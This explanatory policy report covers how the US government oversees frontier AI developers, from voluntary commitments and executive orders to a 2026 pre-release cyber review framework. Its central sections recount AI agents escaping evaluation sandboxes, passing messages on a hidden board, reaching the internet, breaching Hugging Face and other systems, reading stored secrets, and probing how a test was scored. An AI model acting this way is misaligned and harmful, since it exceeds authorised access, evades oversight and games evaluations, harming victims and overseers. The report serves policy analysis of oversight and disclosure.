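Other changes gave the companies more discretion. Testing and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts, and testers were to consider the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This made some sense for newcomers such as Nvidia, whose main business was chips, and Salesforce, whose main business was business software, because a promise written for OpenAI did not suit them well.

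### Did the companies keep their word?

Nobody in government was responsible for checking whether the companies kept the commitments they had signed. In December 2024, nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, was still writing to Amazon's press office to ask what progress the company had made.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest assessment of whether companies kept their promises. The researchers turned phrases from the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only if the documents showed that the company had met that part of its promise. Two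 of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The July 2023 group averaged 69 percent and the September group about 45. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

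| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Share information | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research social harms | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems | 3 | 35% |

The study gives two average scores for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The summary lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, for an average of 17 percent, while the detailed results give it full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting weights in either case.

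Many companies passed the questions about marking AI-generated sound and images because they did not make models that produce either, so the average for that commitment, the highest of any, overstates how well companies did. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The most important question for the White House was whether companies shared non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on this question, because they had signed agreements that let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium that the centre had set up, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members used it to share such information with officials.

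A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Except for the commitment on public reporting, companies had never agreed to publish what they did, and a firm may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some companies might also have done the same work without being asked, so a high score does not prove that the White House changed anything. These gaps reflect poorly on the advisers who designed the commitments, because they obtained public promises without arranging for anyone to check them. As a result, even a careful study more than a year later could measure only what companies chose to disclose.

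### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his main AI order on 30 October 2023, after his advisers had spent months preparing it. PCAST, his council of outside science advisers, discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his Cabinet. Biden's final review with his aides took 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, according to Fortune (2023). Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported that Obama had also helped. The order created a White House AI Council, chaired by Bruce Reed, to coordinate the agencies' work.

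Most of the order gave instructions to agencies, but section 4.2 also affected developers. It directed the commerce secretary to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected them from theft or attack. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it guarded them, and how the model had performed in safety tests.

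Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

A common rule of thumb shows what 10^26 means. The number of operations in training is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with one trillion weights would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments:

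6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

Outside researchers estimate GPT-4 at about a fifth of that amount, so the reporting duty, like the July promises, was aimed mainly at future models.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The two thresholds let the department learn about both training runs and the machines that could carry them out.

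### The legal mechanism

Biden could require AI companies to report to the government because section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports and records by regulation, subpoena or other means, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined or jailed for up to a year. The Commerce Department had already used this power to survey defence suppliers.

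Congress had given the president the power to impose the duty, and Biden directed the commerce secretary to apply it to the company. He thus claimed the congressional authorisation that Truman had lacked in the steel case.

Critics replied that Congress had passed the act to secure defence supplies, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise the safety of commercial products. Defenders could point to the breadth of section 705, the military importance of AI, and the fact that the order demanded only information and did not forbid anyone to train or release a model. No court ruled on whether the act allowed Biden to use it this way.

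In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, including about their safety tests. The department did not publish these reports, which the act generally treats as confidential when they contain business secrets. In September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

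### What survived the change of president

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The reporting duty was the toughest measure Biden's advisers had helped create, and also the easiest to end, because the Commerce Department no longer had an instruction to collect reports once the order was gone. The department's proposed regulation went no further. If the department had adopted it in time, revoking the order would not have removed it, and the department would have had to withdraw it formally, probably after inviting public comment. Section 705 is a law, so another president could make the same demand as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

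Wang and colleagues point out that Trump did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments, which were to last until regulations replaced them. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. The company replied that it still stood by them. But a company that quietly dropped a commitment would have had little to fear, because the people who had negotiated it had left the White House and the new advisers had other priorities.

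New officials decide whether to keep an earlier administration's plans and principles. Trump's team dropped the Blueprint, which remains on the archived Biden website. But in April 2025 the team asked the public for ideas for a new edition of the 2016 research plan.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

OSTP asked the public for suggestions for the plan that Trump had ordered in January 2025, and received more than 10,000 comments. Among the frontier developers that replied, OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from the growing number of state AI laws, and Anthropic wanted the government to become better at testing models for threats to national security.

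Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, published the AI Action Plan on 23 July. It recommends more than 90 actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership abroad. Most entries name the federal bodies that should do the work. The plan includes both requests in some form, recommending tests for dangerous abilities and suggesting that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award money.

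The plan imposed no duties on developers. Each recommendation needed an agency with the legal power and the money to carry it out, or a further order from the president. Trump signed three such orders on the same day, on data centres, AI exports and the political neutrality of models that the government buys. The last order relied on the government's power as a customer to set conditions for its suppliers, which does not apply to companies that sell it nothing.

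The two administrations also disagreed about the advisers' role. In 2023, Prabhakar compared AI to medicines before clinical trials, when buyers could not know whether a powder would help or kill them. Trump described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Advisers in both administrations wanted the government to test models for dangers, but Biden's backed testing with a requirement that companies report to the government, while Trump's relied on agreements with the companies.

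### The December 2025 order on state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump issued Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told federal officials to use lawsuits, grant conditions and their agencies' powers against state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, but he did not claim to cancel any state law himself.

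The order gives the AI czar, then Sacks, and the APST, Kratsios, the following parts:

| Section | Who must act | Task | Adviser's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Czar and APST consulted |
| 4 | Commerce secretary | Publish a review that identifies "onerous" state laws | Czar and APST consulted |
| 5(a) | Commerce secretary | Deny some broadband money to states with such laws | None |
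| 5(b) | All agencies | Consider similar conditions for other grants | Czar consulted |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin deciding whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Czar consulted |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Explain when the ban on deceptive practices overrides state law | Czar consulted |
| 8 | Czar and APST | Draft a proposal for a federal law | Joint authors |

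The czar had a part in six of the seven tasks and the APST in three, but for most of these the order only required others to consult them. Consultation let Sacks see each decision early and argue his case, but he had no veto. The only task the two advisers had to carry out themselves was the legislative proposal, and Trump had ruled out using it to override laws on child safety, most rules for data centres, or laws on the states' own use of AI.

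None of the seven tasks was to monitor a company, but two concerned what companies must disclose. Section 4 required the commerce secretary to look for state laws that might force developers to report information in a way that violated the Constitution. In section 6, by contrast, Trump asked the FCC to consider a standard that could have required developers nationwide to report on their models, but he did not ask it to adopt one, and it was uncertain whether the FCC's statute covered AI models. Eleven months after Trump ended the federal reporting duty, his administration was preparing to challenge some of the remaining state duties before deciding whether to replace them with a federal one.

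## How does the White House learn what an AI company is doing?

White House advisers learn about frontier AI developers from many people, few of whom are required to tell them anything. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in their 2026 policy memo, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, that no federal rule requires companies to report on the models they use internally or on incidents involving those models. Advisers therefore depend on what companies choose to tell them and on what agencies and outsiders notice.

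### Calls and meetings with executives

The simplest way for the White House to learn what an AI company is doing is to ask its chief executive. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, did so on 17 April 2026, when she met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts. Before the meeting, a White House official said the administration was talking to leading developers about their models and about software security, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. The official added that any new technology the government might use would need a technical evaluation period.

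Afterwards the White House called the meeting productive and said it had covered collaboration and the balance between innovation and safety. The summary did not include what Wiles learned about the model. When reporters asked Trump that day whether Anthropic had been to the White House, he said he had no idea, Newsmax reported. In February he had said that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want better relations, which probably made it more willing to answer questions.

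Mythos caused days of round-the-clock calls inside the administration, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a September Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. In the months after a dispute in May over a planned executive order, Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss the risks of AI and possible safeguards. White House officials also held regular calls with Sam Altman of OpenAI and with executives at Anthropic. The near-daily meetings let officials share what they knew, but they needed the calls, or an agency's work, to learn anything new about a company.

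In a call, an adviser can ask about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. But he has to know what to ask, and some White House aides were still learning about AI and asking people in the industry how things worked. The executive may not know the answer either. In the week after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Altman probably could not have told the White House about it because, by OpenAI's account, its staff had not yet linked the attack to its models.

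Chief executives also went directly to Trump. Some officials told companies that this made it hard to build agreement, especially because the companies often disagreed with one another. It also complicates monitoring, because the president may hear a claim about a model before his staff can check it.

The White House arranged a meeting for 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others about its new framework for reviewing models before release. Gold reported in *White House to meet with top AI companies* that people at several companies complained that the administration had not named any person or organisation in the White House to lead its dealings with them. The AI czar's post was vacant at the time. Those leading the work included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cairncross, who was then National Cyber Director.

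Officials said several parts of the government had to be involved because AI affects so many areas. That is reasonable for making policy, but a company that discovers a break-in needs to know whom to call. If it warns the Commerce Department, the cyber office may not hear about the break-in for days. Clayton's appointment as AI czar in October gave companies a more obvious contact.

The government and an AI company can stay in contact during a serious dispute. On 15 September Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, discussed safety risks in a virtual meeting with Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. The Pentagon was still blacklisting Anthropic, which was still suing over it. A defence official said the department "maintains contact with frontier AI companies" but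 had not changed its position on Anthropic.

A company can stop these conversations at any time or send someone who knows very little. But it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to federal officials about something important in a matter they are responsible for. An executive who simply doesn't mention an incident, however, usually hasn't broken federal law.

### Published reports and government tests

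When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card" that describes the model's abilities, the safety tests it went through and the dangers that remain. Some companies also publish risk reports, which assess their models' dangers and the strength of their safeguards. Advisers can read these documents without asking permission, and they contain more technical detail than an executive is likely to give in a call. But the company chooses the tests and writes the text, and it can leave out what it considers secret or embarrassing.

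System cards usually describe models that a company is releasing. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype it never intended to release. An adviser could have read all of OpenAI's published system cards without learning that this model existed.

Reports on incidents have similar gaps. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work. The two organisations noted that the misbehaviour began in May and continued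 after 13 July, but those events were outside their assignment. They also did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the misbehaviour, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

Test results from government agencies are more independent because the testers do not work for the company. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of Mythos before Wiles met Amodei. AISI found that the model was a "step up" from earlier models and could exploit poorly protected systems. The National Security Agency and the CIA took part in some of the White House team's evaluations of how hostile groups or states could misuse AI.

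These tests measure what a model can do, but they don't show what it is doing inside the company. AISI had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, and found it increasingly able to carry out long and complex cyber operations. That was a useful warning about the model's abilities, but officials could not learn from it that OpenAI's safeguards were failing.

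Occasionally a tester is present when something goes wrong. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during evaluations by outside organisations, including AISI. American developers can avoid this scrutiny because submitting models to federal testers is voluntary.

### Police and intelligence agencies

A company cannot stop the victim of an attack from going to the police. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to its systems to law enforcement by 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The FBI already knew about the attack when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face.

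The FBI's information was incomplete, however. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a frontier developer because the attack was so sophisticated, but only OpenAI had the records that could confirm it. The FBI declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether it told the White House.

Unlike White House advisers, federal investigators can obtain search warrants and subpoenas. But investigators must first suspect a crime, and a model may behave dangerously inside a company without anyone breaking the law. The Justice Department has also traditionally limited what it tells the White House about open cases, to keep politics out of them.

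Intelligence agencies can learn that a foreign government is trying to steal a developer's model weights, perhaps before the developer knows. They learn less about the developer itself, because statutes and presidential orders restrict spying on Americans, including American companies. Those restrictions apply to Clayton as Director of National Intelligence, and his White House jobs do not exempt him.

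### Rivals, customers and employees

Some customers see a model before the public does. Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and others early access to Mythos so that they could repair important software. A bank that found the model alarming could call the Treasury, whose secretary was already worried about cyberattacks on banks. But customers see only the version the company gives them, and a contract can restrict what they say about it.

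Rivals know enough about the technology to judge whether a company's claims are plausible. In April Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that other companies would have systems like Mythos within a few months. Advisers have to allow for commercial motives. Sacks, by then the former AI czar, said that whenever Anthropic was scaring people, you had to ask whether it was a tactic, although he thought the company was mostly right about the cyber risk. A competitor may also hear about a problem before the White House does. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

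Employees are in the best position to warn the government. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw one of the company's models using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. An employee who told an official at that point could have given the government a chance to ask questions before anyone was harmed.

The employees who spoke out publicly in 2026 mostly made broader arguments. Gold reported that more than 1,200 senior staff at the largest AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter asking the government to create tools for slowing the development of advanced models. In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that he accused both companies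 of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

Coxon's experience made his opinion worth hearing, but an adviser would have needed details of particular models or incidents to act on it. Michael, at the Pentagon, publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill all humans. Companies can discourage employees from disclosing information through confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal, although these agreements generally cannot stop an employee from reporting a crime to the authorities.

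### Reporters and outside researchers

Reporters talk to employees who would not risk calling a government office. After OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, four people, including a Hugging Face co-founder, told Reuters that the two companies had not spoken until 20 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeated those findings and included OpenAI's reply that they contained several inaccuracies. OpenAI did not specify any, so an official reading the report would have had trouble judging who was right.

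A company can hinder reporters by refusing to answer questions. At a meeting with journalists on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but did not give a publication date at the time.

Outside researchers can sometimes find evidence without the company's help. In early September a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's models had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, an old German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The site's pages had disappeared, but the researchers rebuilt them from the editing history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026),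 OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

This kind of investigation depends on models leaving public traces. Researchers would have much less to examine if a model misbehaved only on its developer's own network.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a test in which OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models were working as "agents", carrying out long tasks on their own by running programs and using other software. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. To keep them from doing harm, it ran them in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no direct access to the internet.

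The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, and they found flaws in it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had been using the store to leave each other messages since May, and had also found a way to reach the internet through it. On 4 July their activity crashed the store. The security team opened an investigation the next day, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

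The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents took part. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including some for a tool OpenAI used to detect attacks.

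Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it after two days. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate suspicious activity in their systems, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, about ten days after the attack began, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal.

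Accounts differ on when OpenAI first knew. Two people told Reuters that the company realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's statement of 16 July. In its announcement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Five weeks later it added that one of its teams had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July investigation had not known about the message board or understood its importance.

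Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman in September that OpenAI had known of the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. Both accounts could be largely true. Someone at the company had noticed the behaviour, but the people who decided to restart the tests may not have understood it.

A White House official told Reuters on 23 July that Kratsios, the science adviser, had been briefed on the attack and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The official did not say who had briefed Kratsios or when. There is no evidence that the briefing came before the public announcement, though it may have.

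Parts of what Kratsios heard in July probably soon needed correcting. OpenAI first said that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also needed several weeks to establish when the trouble had started. An adviser who relied only on the first briefing would have understood the attack poorly, even if the company had told him everything it knew at the time.

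### How long did disclosure take?

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed further incidents, in which its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In one case, a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reported that Meta had also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

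OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack found more cases. In one, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and bypassed its access controls. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later, and said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language report, attributes the account of the break-in to Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister.

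OpenAI's agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways during the summer. One logged in with credentials it had found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau, and others shared public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that an agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, OpenAI confirmed the first two cases, was still investigating the third, and said none was a breach. Transluce found more activity on the sites of the Justice Department and five states, but could not trace all of it to OpenAI.

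The table compares these incidents. "Unclear" means that public accounts do not settle the point.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When a government was told | When the White House was told | When the public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | First signs in late May; connected on 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | By 23 July | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
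| Anthropic's three breaches | Tests from April onwards | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed them |
| Gemini's entry into three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, Australia | Unclear | September | OpenAI's review |
| US government sites | Summer | Unclear | In the weeks before 25 September | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI's review and Transluce |
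| DSEwiki posts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September | Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective |

Google's case is the least clear. In late September, Hindustan Times named Google among the developers whose agents had been involved in such incidents, but gave no dates or details for Google's Gemini models.

The Hugging Face attack is the only one of these incidents that a White House adviser is known to have heard about, and an official confirmed this two days after OpenAI's public announcement. Advisers may well have learned of others in private. For example, once the agencies knew about the activity on their own websites, any of them could have told the White House. But there is no public evidence that a company's disclosure let the White House learn of an incident before everyone else, and such early notice is one of the main reasons for advisers to stay in touch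 with companies.

Some of the delay was due to ignorance rather than secrecy. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and announced its role the next day. In the Medicare case, if the review that began after the July attack was the first to uncover the entry, OpenAI knew about it for at most 52 of the 84 days. A legal duty to report could shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but a company cannot report what it has not noticed, so it also needs to monitor its own models better.

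The government did not do much better at noticing AI agents on its own websites. No agency indicated in its published reply that it had noticed the agents before OpenAI or Transluce did. The harm seems to have been slight, which may explain why nobody raised an alarm earlier. The SEC said it was not aware of any unauthorised access to non-public information, the Commerce Department said the census data was already public, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its systems.

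Voluntary disclosure has revealed a lot. OpenAI published the agents' messages and parts of their reasoning, let outside researchers into its offices and admitted mistakes that damaged its reputation. Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that a company facing fines would have been more cautious, on its lawyers' advice. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so OpenAI's openness may also have encouraged other companies to check their records.

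However, the companies decided what to investigate and when to publish it. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was dealing with the most serious ones first. That is a sensible way to run an investigation, but it means the company judges how serious an incident is before any official can. The DSEwiki case became public only because outsiders found it. The table also inevitably makes disclosure look better than it is, because it cannot include incidents that a company kept secret or never noticed.

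By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the White House's voluntary review framework to models that a company uses only internally. This extension would have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had chosen to take part.

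They also suggest that Congress ask every developer how many times in the past year a model inside the company went beyond its authorised limits, for example by escaping a sandbox or using a password nobody had given it. Congress would then ask how many of those events the company reported to a government body, the people affected or the public. A White House adviser could ask the same questions on a call with a developer.

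## How does the government test an AI model before its release?

The voluntary review framework that Covino and colleagues want to extend comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the framework, a developer can give the federal government a new model to examine before outside organisations receive it. The order covers only the danger posed by a model's ability to attack computer systems. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre also examines models for other dangers, under separate agreements with developers.

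### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to build a secret test and design a framework for submitting models. The Pentagon had to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, and Homeland Security through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their systems.

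The government tests the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models through a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The order also requires a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".

The framework gives developers three options. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that will receive the model early.

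Early access is mainly meant to help defenders. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. A bank with early access might find a flaw in its payment software, and the clearinghouse could then send the fix to other banks before criminals had a similar model.

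The 30 days end on the developer's planned date for releasing the model "to other trusted partners". Many news reports, including Gold's, describe this period as the 30 days before public release, which may come weeks later. A draft Trump decided not to sign in May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, and the order expressly preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer would need a contract or another law to sue an agency that kept its model for 40 days or leaked its details.

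### What a secret benchmark can measure

In a typical cyber benchmark, testers give a model a program with a known flaw, let the model use ordinary hacking tools, and check whether it gains control. Its score is the share of tasks it completes. The government has not published the NSA's tasks, its scoring rule or its threshold.

The score depends on how the testers run the test as well as on the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular task in 20 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

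1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The same model therefore looks much stronger if it gets ten attempts instead of one. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks necessary knowledge will probably fail every time. But an attacker can usually keep trying, so a single-attempt test may understate the danger. The testers must also decide how much computing time to allow and whether to switch off the model's refusals. A developer who did not know these choices would learn little from a threshold of, say, 60 percent.

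There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them, or adjust the model to score just below the threshold. Foreign governments could learn from them which attacks American officials fear most. But, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out, developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

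The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but many depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist pressure from the Pentagon.

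### Where the advisers come in

White House advisers have a right to be heard at two stages, but the order does not give them the decision at either.

| Task | Who decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury secretary; defence secretary, through the NSA director; homeland security secretary, through the CISA director | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; APST; commerce secretary, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
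| Make the determination about covered models | NSA director | National Cyber Director; APST; CISA director; other Pentagon officials as appropriate |
| Choose trusted partners | Developer and federal government together | Nobody named |

The wording of the second task is a little unclear. After telling the departments to determine the threshold, the order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. On a strict reading, the phrase could refer only to setting the threshold. Ropes & Gray and the Federation of American Scientists read it as also covering the decision on each model, which makes more practical sense because somebody has to apply the threshold.

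The NSA director must consult the advisers but does not have to follow their advice. Suppose the director thinks a new model falls just short of the threshold, while Kratsios, the APST, thinks it is too dangerous to ignore. Kratsios cannot designate the model himself, but he can make his case to the director and, if that fails, to the president.

The commerce secretary had to be consulted on the design of the system, but is not on the list for decisions about covered models. The omission is surprising because the Commerce Department's testing centre has examined unreleased models since 2024. The NSA director can still ask the centre for advice, but the order does not require it.

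### One model, from January to April

Suppose an invented developer, Alder, plans to give its new model, Heron, to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Thirty days before 1 March is 30 January. The order does not set the other dates in the table, so they are examples.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | How Alder may decline | What the order then provides |
|---|---|---|---|
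| 4 January | Alder asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | It need not ask | No penalty, and no power to take Heron for testing |
| 20 January | The NSA director decides that Heron is covered | It cannot veto the decision, but may leave the process | No penalty and no appeal procedure |
| 30 January | Government access begins | It may refuse access or offer fewer days | No penalty; 30 days is a maximum |
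| 8 February | Alder and officials discuss trusted partners | It may reject a suggestion | No way to settle a disagreement |
| 24 February | Officials find a serious problem and ask for a delay | It may refuse | No power to stop the release |
| 1 March | Trusted partners receive Heron | It may change its plans | No duty to keep to the date |
| 1 April | Alder releases Heron to the public | It may release earlier or later | No second review |

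If the government's 30 days of access ended at the public release instead, they would begin on 2 March, the day after the trusted partners received Heron. Officials would then have no time to examine the model before choosing who should have it.

Somebody has to run Heron on the classified benchmark to find out whether it crosses the threshold, so the NSA may need access before Heron is officially covered. The order does not specify whether this earlier access counts towards the 30 days, and it sets no deadline for the NSA director's reply. If the reply came on 10 February, only 19 days would remain before the partner release, and Alder would not have to postpone it.

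Alder may also need employees with security clearances to discuss its results. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to prepare for this and to allow for the 30 days in their release plans.

Alder can decline at almost every stage without a penalty under the order, but declining may still have consequences. Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stay out might find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners themselves. Ropes & Gray expected informal pressure to grow as more competitors took part. The government had also shown in June and July, before the framework was ready, that it could use other means to influence who received a new model.

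### What is known about the August framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August government staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies.

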